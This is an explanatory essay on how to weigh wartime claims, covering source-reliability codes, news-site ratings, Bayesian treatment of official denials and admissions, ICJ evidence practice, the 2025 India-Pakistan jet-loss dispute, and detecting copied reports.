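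| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, has given valid information before | 3 | Possibly true: no confirmation, reasonably logical, agrees with some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, has given valid information before | 4 | Doubtful: no confirmation, possible but not logical, no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: not logical, and other information contradicts it |
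| F | No basis for a judgement | 6 | No basis for a judgement |

F and 6 mean that there is too little information to make a rating, not that the rating is low. A system that converted the letters into scores in alphabetical order would rate a spokesperson with no track record (F) below one known to lie (E).

The analyst should judge the letter and the number separately, so that a source's letter doesn't determine the number its claim receives. Nazi Germany deserved an E in 1943, but its claim that the Soviet secret police had carried out the Katyn killings did not deserve a 5.

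An Israeli denial from 2025 shows how the rating works. On 23 March, Israeli troops near Rafah, in southern Gaza, killed 15 Palestinian medics and other aid workers. The army denied having attacked an ambulance at random and said the vehicles had approached suspiciously, without headlights or emergency signals. This example rates only the claim about the lights. The army was well placed to know because it had soldiers on the spot, but its record of describing such incidents accurately is mixed. A C seems fair for the source. On the first day, an analyst with no other account of the lights could have given the claim a 3 if it fitted what else was known, or a 6 otherwise. In early April, *The New York Times* published a video from a dead medic's phone that showed the vehicles with their headlights and flashing lights on. The number then becomes a 5, and the army itself said its first account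 had been mistaken.

The reliability letter should change much less, because one incident is a small part of a source's record. An analyst who lowered it straight to E might then reject the army's next list of its own dead, even though that list would very likely be correct.

### How analysts use the two ratings

In practice, the two ratings tend to match. The earliest numbers come from a US Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in 1968. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, reports that fewer than half of the reports in the exercise had ratings. Of the ratings officers assigned, 87% matched on the two scales (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2.

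Matching ratings can be correct, because reliable sources tend to send true reports. But when Baker and Mace then compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with the instructors' answers, the two differed about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% of the time on credibility. A flow diagram meant to guide the officers made no difference. Irwin and Mandel, in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019), suggest that B2 is so popular partly because it presents a report as useful without making the analyst look overconfident or uncritical.

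Samet tested how 37 Army captains near the end of an intelligence course interpreted the codes. The captains did the same tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, each captain saw only one of a report's two ratings and estimated the chance of each possible value for the other. Ten captains (27%) answered as if the scales were independent, as the Army's manual required. The other 27 expected an A to come with a 1, a B with a 2, and so on.

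In another task, the captains estimated the probability that a report was true given each rating. Their average was 86% for a "completely reliable" source and 57% for a "fairly reliable" one. Individual answers for "fairly reliable" ranged from 40% to 80%, so one officer thought a report more likely false than true when another, given the same rating, thought it probably true. The numbers affected the estimates more than the letters did. Moving from the best letter to the worst lowered a report's average probability by 28 percentage points, while moving from the best number to the worst lowered it by 61. The captains still thought a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) was about 75% likely to be true.

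These are small samples of trainees, and 16 of the 37 had never used the scales before the course. Samet also excluded 12 other officers for incoherent answers, which probably makes the scales look clearer than they were in practice.

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*. Participants saw codes such as A5 or E1, without any actual report, and rated the information on 100-point sliders. Unlike Samet's captains, they mostly gave the two scales similar weight when judging accuracy. When asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts gave more weight to the source's letter, although the question was not about the source. The wording of a question can therefore change which rating people weigh more heavily, and it seems plausible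 that the same would happen with a language model.

An earlier study by Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) found that analysts gave less repeatable answers when the letter and number conflicted. Kelly and colleagues reanalysed those data with a different measure of error and did not find the pattern. It is therefore still unclear whether mismatched ratings confuse people.

Samet argued that the drift is partly logical. If an analyst knows only who sent a report, the best estimate of its truth is the source's record, so the number has to depend on the letter. This becomes a problem when someone treats the two as separate evidence. If a ministry's claim got a 3 only because the ministry is rated C, a system that combines the two ratings counts the same doubt twice. The code works only if the number rests on something besides the source's name, such as a video or a second witness. Without such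 evidence, the correct rating is 6.

Samet proposed replacing the pair with a single probability based on all the evidence, while keeping a running record of each source's accuracy in the background. Of the 37 captains, 21 liked the idea of a single scale.

### Scores for news sites

Commercial raters have built something similar for the web. NewsGuard, an American company, has journalists assess news sites against nine criteria worth a total of 100 points. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

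| NewsGuard criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
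| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard's score measures professional habits, which makes sense for most news but works less well for war propaganda. In principle, a state broadcaster could repeatedly publish falsehoods and gather information irresponsibly, lose 40 points, and still score 60, which NewsGuard labels "credible with exceptions". An outlet loses no points directly for being state-controlled as long as it discloses who owns it.

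*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. It then filled in missing scores statistically and used the pattern common to the sets to give each of 11,520 websites a single rating. A developer's choice of rating company therefore probably matters little for the broad ordering of sites.

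Language models can also rate sources themselves. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news outlets. Larger models more often declined because they lacked information, and smaller ones were more likely to invent an answer. The models' ratings correlated at about 0.8 with one another but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with those of human experts, depending on the version of the study. The models also favoured left-leaning American outlets. These models are now old, but the gap between the two correlations is a clear warning against treating agreement between models as independent confirmation, since they had presumably learned from much of the same text.

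*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings with those of NewsGuard and another rating service, and found that the models link credibility to particular features of language. If that still holds, an official statement in sober institutional prose could score higher than a frightened witness's post, regardless of which is true.

Agreement among human raters has the same limitation. Raters may share criteria, read each other's work, or rely on an outlet's reputation. A high correlation across thousands of sites also comes largely from easy comparisons, such as Reuters against a hoax site. Raters could agree on all of those and still disagree about whether Anadolu or Al Jazeera is the better source on Syria. Agreement also doesn't test a site's claims against what happened. In early 2003 almost any panel would have ranked *The New York Times* near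 the top, but the paper's reports on Iraqi weapons were wrong. Showing accuracy requires sampling a source's claims, waiting for better evidence, and counting how many were right.

### Ratings for a country at war

Such a count would need to be kept separately for each topic, because a source can be reliable on one and unreliable on another. Samet suggested in 1975 that the Army might keep separate reliability ratings for different categories of information from the same source. For example, the death totals that Gaza's health ministry gave in earlier wars came close to the final figures. But in October 2023, within hours of an explosion at al-Ahli hospital, the ministry blamed an Israeli strike, and American, French and Canadian intelligence agencies later judged that a misfired Palestinian rocket was the more likely cause. A single score for the ministry would make its death counts look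 less reliable than they are, or its early claims about responsibility look more reliable.

The rating sets also concentrate on news sites, while the relevant sources in a war are often ministries, military commands and their social media accounts. These could in principle be rated by their record, but the samples are small. Suppose later evidence settles 20 of a military's claims about its own airstrikes, and 16 prove correct. The observed rate is 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Based on how Samet's captains interpreted the labels on average, that range includes both "usually reliable" and "completely reliable" and nearly includes "fairly reliable". The 20 claims also won't be a random sample, since investigators look hardest at the strikes that seem suspicious. For most militaries and most topics, the evidence would support only a wide range or an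 F.

Ratings also go out of date fastest during war, when people most need them. *Novaya Gazeta*, an independent Russian newspaper whose editor had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, removed its reports on the invasion of Ukraine in early March 2022 because of a new censorship law, and stopped publishing later that month. Its owners and editor had not changed, and a score from February would still have described its standards accurately, but by April it could no longer report on the war. A rating scheme built for wartime would start reviewing every outlet in a country on the day that country starts fighting or passes such a law, rather than wait for the next annual review.

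## Weighing an official claim by what the speaker stands to gain

A reliability rating covers a source's whole record, so a military's denial that it bombed a clinic gets the same grade as its admission that it did. Most people would trust the admission more. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, explains why they are right and roughly how much more trust the admission deserves.

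### What a denial or an admission is worth

Let S be the claim that a military made a certain strike, and D its denial. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of S after the denial as P(D|S) × P(S) / P(D), where P(D|S) means the chance of a denial if the military did make the strike. The same formula with "not S" gives the probability that it didn't. Dividing one by the other removes P(D), which is hard to estimate, and leaves the theorem in odds form:

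$$\frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(\text{not } S \mid D)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(D \mid S)}{P(D \mid \text{not } S)}$$

To update the odds that a claim is true after an official states it, multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the official making the statement if the claim is true divided by the probability if it is false. The speaker's interests matter because they affect those two probabilities.

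The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the other evidence makes it 50% likely that a military carried out a strike, which is odds of 1 to 1. If the military would deny 80% of the strikes it carried out and 95% of those it didn't, the likelihood ratio of a denial is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The denial lowers the probability only to about 46%, because the military would probably have issued it either way.

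Now suppose the military usually admits its mistakes and would deny only 30% of the strikes it made. The ratio falls to 0.32, and the same denial lowers the probability to 24%.

An admission, by contrast, is a statement against interest, meaning one that harms the party making it. Suppose the first military would admit 10% of the strikes it made and 0.2% of those it didn't. An admission is then 50 times as likely if it made the strike, which raises the probability that it did from 50% to 98%. The admission is strong evidence even though this military seldom admits anything, because false admissions are much rarer.

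With the same numbers, the chance of no comment is 10% if the military made the strike and 4.8% if it didn't, so a refusal to comment would raise the probability that it made the strike to about 68%. But silence from a military that never comments on its operations isn't evidence either way.

Denials can also cancel out. If only two militaries could have fired a missile, and both have the first military's habits, their denials leave the odds unchanged. If one of them usually admits its mistakes, as in the second example, the two denials raise the probability that the other one fired from 50% to 73%. A good record therefore makes a government's true denials more believable, whichever side it is on.

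A denial would point towards guilt only if the military were more likely to deny strikes it had made than strikes it hadn't.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a speaker who knows some quantity and a listener who acts on what the speaker says about it. They showed that when the two want different things, the speaker can credibly convey only a range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, and the theorem stands.

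An invented example in the standard version of the model shows why the public can't rely on exact figures. A ministry has lost between 0 and 100 vehicles, with every number equally likely, and it wants the public to believe a figure 10 below the truth. If people took its figures at face value, a ministry that had lost 50 would announce 40. People would learn to add 10, the ministry would start announcing 30, and so on until the exact figures meant nothing.

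A vague report can be credible even when the ministry wants people to believe it lost 10 fewer vehicles than it did. Suppose it reports either "70 or fewer" or "more than 70", and people guess the middle of the range, 35 or 85. If it lost 80, it wants people to believe 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it has no reason to lie. If it lost 60, it wants people to believe 50, which is closer to 35, so it truthfully gives the lower range. If it wanted to shift belief by only 2 vehicles, it could credibly distinguish up to five ranges. If it wanted to shift belief by 25 or more, its reports would carry no information.

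In the model, people know exactly what the ministry wants, so their beliefs are less precise but not wrong on average. Real audiences and language models often don't know how far a ministry wants to shift their beliefs, so they can also be misled.

Checkable details make an official claim somewhat more informative. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces a different kind of model to 1981 work by Grossman and Milgrom. In this kind of model, speakers can withhold information but can't lie about it. Listeners then assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, so anyone whose information is better than that has a reason to disclose it. That reasoning is weaker in war, because militaries also keep quiet for security reasons. But a denial that gives a time, a place and a serial number still deserves more weight than one without such details, since outsiders may be able to prove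 it false.

Penalties for lying also make official claims more informative. In Kartik's model, where lying carries a penalty, speakers still exaggerate, but listeners who expect this can recover much of the truth. Officials who testify under oath or answer to a parliamentary inquiry face such a penalty. But a penalty doesn't help if it punishes people for contradicting the defence ministry, as Russia's 2022 law does, rather than for saying something false.

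A government that expects to need people to believe it again next month also has a reason to protect its reputation. That reason is most reliable for routine claims. On the eve of the San Carlos landing in 1982, the British defence ministry valued one night's surprise more than its credibility with reporters, and any government might make a similar choice when enough is at stake.

### How the International Court of Justice weighs official evidence

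Judges faced the same problem long before AI developers did. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, over American support for the contra rebels and attacks on Nicaraguan ports. The United States withdrew before the court considered the facts, and sworn statements by ministers on the two sides contradicted each other.

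In *Military and Paramilitary Activities (Judgment)*, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that statements by senior officials are "of particular probative value when they acknowledge facts or conduct unfavourable" to their own state. It noted that courts generally give extra credit to testimony from a witness with nothing to gain or lose, and to whatever a party says against its own interest. The Court would also accept what ministers said on undisputed matters, but it would treat the rest of their evidence "with great reserve", without accusing anyone of lying. It applied this approach to both governments, including the United States, which had withdrawn from the case.

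Nicaragua argued that the United States had confessed by pleading collective self-defence. The court disagreed because the United States had not listed what it had done, but it accepted that the plea acknowledged responsibility for some of the activities. Similarly, when a government calls its air campaign lawful, a model that uses retrieval should not treat the claim as an admission of a particular strike.

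The court treated President Ronald Reagan's public remarks similarly. Nine days after an attack on oil tanks at the port of Corinto, a reporter asked him about the CIA's role, and he defended covert action in general but declined to comment on specific operations. The judges took this, in context, as conceding some American involvement in the attack, though not direct participation by American personnel. Reagan also said in a television interview that Nicaraguan rebels had planted the mines in the country's harbours. The court found that a US president had authorised a government agency to lay mines there and that people paid by the agency had laid them.

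In the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda, the International Court of Justice (2005) explained more fully what evidence it preferred. It said it would be cautious about material prepared specially for the case or coming from a single source. It preferred accounts given at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it gave particular attention to reliable admissions. It also valued testimony gathered by the Porter Commission, a Ugandan judicial inquiry, because experienced judges had tested it by cross-examination.

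These preferences helped each side on different points. Congo claimed that Ugandan troops had joined an airborne attack on 4 August 1998 on the Kitona base, about 1,800 kilometres from Uganda. One of its witness statements came from an interview that a Congolese security official conducted more than three years later. Congo's own documents from 1998 had blamed Rwanda for the operation. Uganda's denials included a sworn statement, prepared for the case, in which its army's chief of staff said that Congo held no Ugandan prisoners of war. The court treated that statement with great reserve too, but concluded that Congo had not proved Ugandan participation in the attack.

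On the fighting in eastern Congo, the court relied on the Ugandan commander, Brigadier General Kazini, who had told the Porter Commission about "the capture of Beni". It accepted his date for the capture, 7 August, over Congo's date of 6 August. *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* complains that the court treated the two sides' evidence unevenly. Uganda had appointed Kateka to the case, which is a reason for caution about his complaint but doesn't refute it.

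AI systems can't copy all of this. In 1986 the court treated press articles as able to support other evidence but not to prove facts by themselves, and a system that followed that rule could say little about a strike that happened last night. But AI systems can adopt the court's practice of finding a claim "not established" without finding it false. The court found that Uganda's presence at Kitona was not established, which is different from finding that Uganda wasn't there.

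### Motive and access by type of claim

A speaker's motive and access both change with the subject of the claim.

| Subject of the claim | What the speaker can know | Usual temptation | What deserves more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own military losses | Nearly everything, after a short delay | To hide or understate them | An admission, usually as a minimum |
| The enemy's losses | Often only an explosion or a lost radar contact | To overstate them | Serial numbers, wreckage, or the enemy's own admission |
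| Civilian deaths | Much more if it controls the ground | To understate those it caused and overstate those the enemy caused | A figure that hurts its case |
| Responsibility for an attack | Its own launches, in detail | To deny an embarrassing attack and claim an impressive one | An admission of a mistake |
| Its intentions | Its own plans | To bluff, reassure or deceive | Costly preparations that fit the words |

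A military has a motive to overstate enemy losses, and honest mistakes also inflate the count. Two pilots may fire at the same aircraft and each report a kill, or a pilot may see smoke from a plane and report a kill, though the plane later lands safely. An inflated figure therefore doesn't prove that anyone lied.

Claims of responsibility need the most care, because an act that a government would be ashamed to admit may be good publicity for an armed group. Islamic State claimed the Las Vegas shooting of October 2017, but the FBI found no evidence that it was involved. An AI system would have accepted that claim if it assumed that claiming responsibility always goes against the speaker's interests.

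### The aircraft losses of May 2025

After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India bombed targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, and the two air forces fought a large battle. Pakistan's military quickly claimed to have shot down five Indian jets: three French-made Rafales, a Su-30 and a MiG-29. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, published a Reuters report of the claim and noted that India had not commented. Pakistan later raised its claim to six.

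India was slow to admit its losses. Indian news outlets reported losses and then deleted the reports. *Operation Sindoor*, an analysis named after India's campaign, says this was probably due to official pressure. On 11 May, a day after the ceasefire, Air Marshal A.K. Bharti told reporters that "losses are a part of combat", according to India Weekly. On 31 May India's most senior officer, General Anil Chauhan, confirmed for the first time that Pakistan had shot down Indian fighters, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. He gave no number and told Bloomberg that "numbers are not important". But he called the claim of six "absolutely incorrect", The Wire reported.

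The two parts of Chauhan's statement deserve different weights. The admission that India lost jets went against its interest, and India would hardly have invented it, so a model can report it as a fact. His denial that the number was six served India's interest, and he would probably have issued it whether India had lost three jets or six. Together, the two parts also closely resemble Crawford and Sobel's vague report, since they place the number between zero and six, excluding both.

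Pakistan's claim of six is weak evidence because Pakistan stood to gain from a higher number. It might well have claimed six even if the true number was three, whether through wishful counting or deceit.

Physical evidence narrows the range. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes a *Washington Post* analysis that found wreckage consistent with a Mirage 2000 and a Rafale. Some of the debris, photographed in Indian-controlled territory, was marked "BS 001". The Wire reported that a Swiss study from January 2026 found visual evidence that India lost that Rafale, a Mirage 2000, and a third aircraft, either a MiG-29 or a Su-30. The third aircraft's type is uncertain because investigators had pictures of an ejection seat that both types use.

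The number of Rafales India lost remains in dispute, and India's own documents conflict. In July 2025 the defence secretary, R.K. Singh, objected to an interviewer's use of "Rafales in the plural". EurAsian Times' *Rafale Mystery Resolved! India’s 35-Jet F4 Upgrade Plan Confirms Single Loss* treats that remark and a plan to upgrade 35 of the original 36 jets as indirect confirmation that one is gone. But in June 2026 the air force invited bids to maintain all 36, and defence officials called this proof that it had lost none, according to IANS's *'Disinformation debunked'* (2026). A maintenance tender is ordinarily good evidence because officials write it for another purpose. This one is weaker because it was issued a year into a public argument about how many jets remained, and the upgrade plan contradicts it.

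Pakistani media have made more specific claims. Aaj News' *Serial numbers of Indian Rafale jets downed by Pakistan revealed* (2025) cites a British aviation magazine that listed four Rafales as lost (BS-001, BS-021, BS-022 and BS-027). Serial numbers make a claim easier to refute. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) disputes the list, citing BS-022's appearance in a Republic Day flypast and August 2026 photographs of BS-001 in flight.

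If those photographs are genuine, either the wreckage came from something else or the Indian air force has painted an old number on another jet. India could easily repaint a number, but Pakistan would have found it hard to plant Rafale debris inside Indian-controlled territory. So India still likely lost one Rafale, though this is less certain than its loss of some jets, which Chauhan's admission establishes regardless of any serial number.

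FlightGlobal's trade directory of the world's air forces for 2027 has since listed 32 active Indian Rafales, down from 35 a year earlier. The Express Tribune's *UK magazine listing points to loss of four Indian Rafales* (2026) gives the Pakistani reading in its headline. But the directory gives no reason for the drop, and its data come mainly from sightings, flight tracking and public documents, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *印度不肯公布战损，英国报告：印军“阵风”又少3架* (2026). An Indian defence official objected that the air force had not supplied the figure. A jet could leave the active list without having been shot down, and the compilers may have relied on the disputed published claims.

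Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026) notes that the directory also lists seven Pakistani Erieye radar planes, down from nine. A model that counts the missing Rafales as evidence of Indian losses has to count the missing Erieyes as evidence of Pakistani losses.

AI systems should discount India's claims about Pakistani losses as much as Pakistan's claims about Indian losses. Sen (2025) reported for Bloomberg that India's air force chief claimed India had hit about a dozen Pakistani aircraft but gave no evidence, and that Pakistan denied any were hit. According to Jaano Junction, Pakistan acknowledged casualties at one air base but disputed the extent of the damage. That admission deserves more weight than Pakistan's denial about aircraft, just as Chauhan's admission deserves more weight than his denial.

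### Forged admissions, misread interests and guessed numbers

An admission is strong evidence only if the speaker actually made it and it harms the speaker's interests. Forgers know that admissions are persuasive, and a forged Iranian admission circulated in 2026. The 1986 court checked where each statement had appeared and whether it was reading the original or a translation. A model can similarly look for the admission on an official channel or in a full recording before giving it extra weight.

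Genuine statements can be tactical. A former contra leader told the court that the CIA had instructed his organisation to claim responsibility for attacks it hadn't carried out, though the judges thought much of his evidence was probably hearsay. A government may also admit a small mistake to distract from a larger one, or admit what photographs have already made undeniable. Chauhan spoke more than three weeks after pictures of the wreckage appeared, so his admission probably did India less harm than it would have on 7 May.

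Outsiders can also misread what a government wants. Before the 2003 invasion, many analysts reasoned that Saddam Hussein would have cooperated fully with weapons inspectors if he had nothing to hide. American inspectors later concluded that he had wanted Iran to think he might still have banned weapons. A system that is unsure of a speaker's interest should move its estimates of how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were true and if it were false closer together. This brings the likelihood ratio towards 1, so the system's conclusion depends more on other evidence.

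The probabilities are guesses, but some conclusions hold even when the probabilities change a lot. The numbers in the table are again invented.

| Statement | Chance if it made the strike | Chance if it didn't | Result from 20% | Result from 50% | Result from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial by a military that usually denies | 80% | 95% | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| Denial by a military that usually admits | 30% | 95% | 7% | 24% | 56% |
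| Admission, false ones almost unknown | 10% | 0.2% | 93% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Admission, false ones uncommon | 10% | 2% | 56% | 83% | 95% |
| Admission that may well be forged | 10% | 5% | 33% | 67% | 89% |

A routine denial changes the probability little, whatever the starting estimate. If the first military denied between 60% and 90% of the strikes it made, its denial would lower a 50% probability that it made a particular strike to between 39% and 49%. An error in the starting estimate would affect the result more.

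The weight an admission deserves is far more sensitive to how often a military confesses to something it didn't do. Suppose researchers examined 100 strikes that a military hadn't made and found no false admissions. The true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and at 3% an admission would raise the probability that the military made the strike from 50% to only 77%. Few militaries have a record that long. Confidence in an admission therefore has to come mostly from confirming that it is authentic and working out what else the speaker could have hoped to gain by making it.

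## Telling independent reports from repeated ones

A search about a war usually returns many pages, but the number that agree matters only if they were reported independently. Dependent reports, which rest on the same original source, add little to one another.

### How one sentence becomes dozens of pages

Suppose a military spokesperson tells a briefing that a strike killed 40 fighters. A news agency sends the sentence to its subscribers, and many of their websites publish it automatically. Other outlets rewrite or translate the agency's story, Telegram channels repost the translations, and AI-written news sites summarise whichever version they find. Any of these steps can easily drop the words "the military said". By evening, thirty pages may give the figure as a fact, even though they all trace back to the spokesperson's statement.

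Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2019), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, tracked French online news in 2013 and found that other outlets reproduced a quarter of stories in under four minutes. Only 33% of the content was original. An outlet that publishes that quickly may have pasted in an agency story, and has rarely had time to contact a hospital itself.

A site's name can also hide where its text comes from. Iran Herald's *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, dated 17 June 2026, has an RT.com byline, and the site's "Network" link leads to the Midwest Radio Network, though the site's name suggests an Iranian newspaper. RT was relaying a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, in a lawsuit over data centres in Memphis, Tennessee.

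A system that counted publishers could find an Iranian, a Russian and an American source agreeing that Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had helped the US attack 2,000 targets. All three reports would rest on the word of one American official, whose government wanted to keep xAI's data centres running and so had a reason to stress their military value. The claim also changed as it was copied. Stanley said "munitions" and credited a larger military system that includes Grok, while the headline has "missiles" and credits Grok.

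Some governments and their supporters deliberately hide where a report came from. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024) found RT's text on mirror sites and on sites posing as local newspapers. Reuters' *Special Report* describes Iranian sites in 16 languages, including Nile Net, which copied an article from Iranian state television on the day it appeared. *Pro-PRC HaiEnergy Campaign Exploits U.S. News Outlets via Newswire Services* (Serabian, Kapellmann Zafra and colleagues, 2023) describes a pro-China campaign that placed its articles on American news sites. In 2022 Meta linked a covert pro-American network to people associated with the US military. The network included fake Persian-language news sites that reused material from American-funded broadcasters.

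### What a copy is worth

A report that copies another adds little evidence. Suppose the odds that a claim is true start even, and each of six reports is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the six reporters worked independently, the likelihood ratios multiply to 64 and the claim becomes 98% likely. If all six quote one briefing, they count as a single report, and the claim is only 67% likely. Two independent reports would make it 80% likely, which is more than six copies would.

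For two reports, R₁ and R₂, and a claim that is either true (T) or false (F), the exact rule is:

$$\frac{P(R_1, R_2 \mid T)}{P(R_1, R_2 \mid F)} = \frac{P(R_1 \mid T)}{P(R_1 \mid F)} \times \frac{P(R_2 \mid R_1, T)}{P(R_2 \mid R_1, F)}$$

An outlet that reprints everything an agency sends will run the story whether or not it is true, so the last fraction is 1 and the copy adds no evidence. If an outlet instead checks claims first, and publishes 90% of true ones and 75% of false ones, the fraction is 1.2 and the probability rises from 67% to 71%.

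Copies of a denial can mislead a system just as badly. A routine denial with a likelihood ratio of 0.84 should lower a 50% probability that a military made a strike to 46%. If the system treated six copies of that denial as six separate denials, it would lower the probability to 26%.

### Truth-discovery algorithms

Truth-discovery algorithms try to work out which of several conflicting values is right, and which sources are accurate, without an answer key. They alternate between the two questions:

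1. Give every source the same starting accuracy.
2. Score each value by adding up the weights of the sources that give it.
3. Re-estimate each source's accuracy from how probable its values now look.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) sets a source's weight at ln(nA/(1−A)), where A is the source's accuracy and n is the number of plausible false values. With ten plausible false values, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 4.5, and one that is right half the time has 2.3.

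This procedure can go wrong when sources copy one another. Copiers agree, so they look accurate and get more weight, which makes their shared values look even more probable. In simulations by Dong and colleagues, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a majority vote.

One way to detect copying between sources is to look for shared errors. A question usually has one true answer and many possible false ones, so independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom make the same mistake. Shared mistakes therefore suggest copying, as identical wrong answers on two exam papers would. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) calls this approach the first Bayesian method to take copying into account.

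In this invented example, five outlets report how many people died in five strikes. Outlets D and E copied C.

| Strike | True toll | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A majority vote gives the wrong toll for strikes 3, 4 and 5. To apply the copying formula, suppose that independent outlets are wrong 20% of the time, that a copier copies 80% of its figures, and that each toll has ten plausible false values. Each true figure that two outlets share then multiplies the odds that one copied the other by 1.2, each shared false figure multiplies them by about 40, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.2.

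If the chance of copying between any two outlets starts at 20%, the odds of copying between C and D rise to more than 23,000 to 1. For A and B, which share four true figures and disagree once, the chance falls to about 9%. The method then counts only the part of each vote that is probably independent. C, D and E together get 1.24 votes, A and B together get 1.92, and the method gets all five tolls right.

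But this calculation identified the errors using the true tolls, which a real system doesn't know. Suppose the system starts from the majority's figures. C, D and E now seem to share only true values, and the chance that C and D are dependent is just 38%. A and B seem to share three errors, so the odds that one copied the other are about 3,900 to 1. C, D and E then get 2.17 votes against 1.2, and the wrong tolls win again. The procedure can therefore select either the true tolls or the copied false ones, depending on which figures it starts from. Dong and colleagues recognised this danger, so their algorithm checks for copying before the first vote.

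The researchers tested the method on listings from 877 online bookstores, using it to determine who wrote 1,263 books, and checked the results for 100 of those books against their covers. A simple vote among the bookstores was right for 71% of the 100. Detecting copies raised that to 83%, and also weighing each bookstore's accuracy raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten most-copied bookstores was right for 58%, so being copied often was not a sign of accuracy.

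Detecting copying by looking for shared errors is harder in war reporting for three reasons. First, independent reporters can share an error, because a death toll that was correct in the morning may be wrong by night. Second, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out, the method fails when sources copy from a good source, since they share few errors. Third, outlets that are usually right may all repeat one false official claim.

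Dong and colleagues simulated something close to this third case. Even 1,000 crude copiers could not establish one false value against 25 ordinary sources, five of which were independent. But four copiers were enough if the source they copied was right about everything else and they sometimes supplied values of their own. The newspapers that reported the second Gulf of Tonkin attack in 1964 were in much the same position, since their coverage of other subjects was mostly accurate.

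Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested the problem on AI agents answering multiple-choice questions. When most agents gave the same wrong answer, using shared errors to detect copies resulted in about 46% accuracy. Grouping agents by their underlying model and giving each group about one vote resulted in about 86%. When the wrong agents' origin was hidden, grouping agents by how often they agreed resulted in about 72%.

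That discount lowers accuracy when the largest group is right. On a benchmark of general knowledge, grouping agents by underlying model beat a majority vote in 98% of random mixes whose largest group was weaker than the other agents. It lost in 84% of the mixes whose largest group was the most accurate. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could distinguish the two cases without checking some answers. On three of the four tests, using 20 checked answers to choose the best agent beat every method of combining the agents' answers.

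The results come from exam questions rather than news, but they suggest that a system should trace where reports came from before it looks for patterns of agreement. They also suggest checking a few claims against physical evidence. A retrieval system can weigh each group of reports by its original source instead of giving every group one vote. William Branigin's account of the Najaf checkpoint shooting in 2003 would still be one report if a hundred papers had reprinted it, but it deserved more weight than the military statement it contradicted.

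### Tracing reports to their origin

In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) group cited pages by their "evidence root", the original act of fact-gathering behind each one. They audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed a correctness check, but a third (85) relied on several pages that traced back to the same root.

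Several signs can reveal a shared root, and each has exceptions.

| What the pages share | What it suggests | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The same quotation | One briefing, document or agency story | Several reporters heard it, which confirms the words but not the claim |
| The same figure | One count | Separate counts of a small number of dead can match |
| The same timestamp, or nearly | Automatic republication | Outlets may publish separate work when an embargo ends |
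| The same named official | One person's account | The official may have released records that others then checked |
| The same mistake or odd translation | Copied text | Two translators can make the same error independently |

An explicit credit such as "according to AP" is even clearer. A page with the phrase "multiple outlets report" has no root of its own, so Zhao and colleagues assign it to the root of the reports it summarises.

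One test of whether a report is separate evidence is whether it could exist if the official had never spoken. Satellite images of a crater, photographs of missile fragments, hospital admission records, and interviews with witnesses the reporter reached directly all meet this test.

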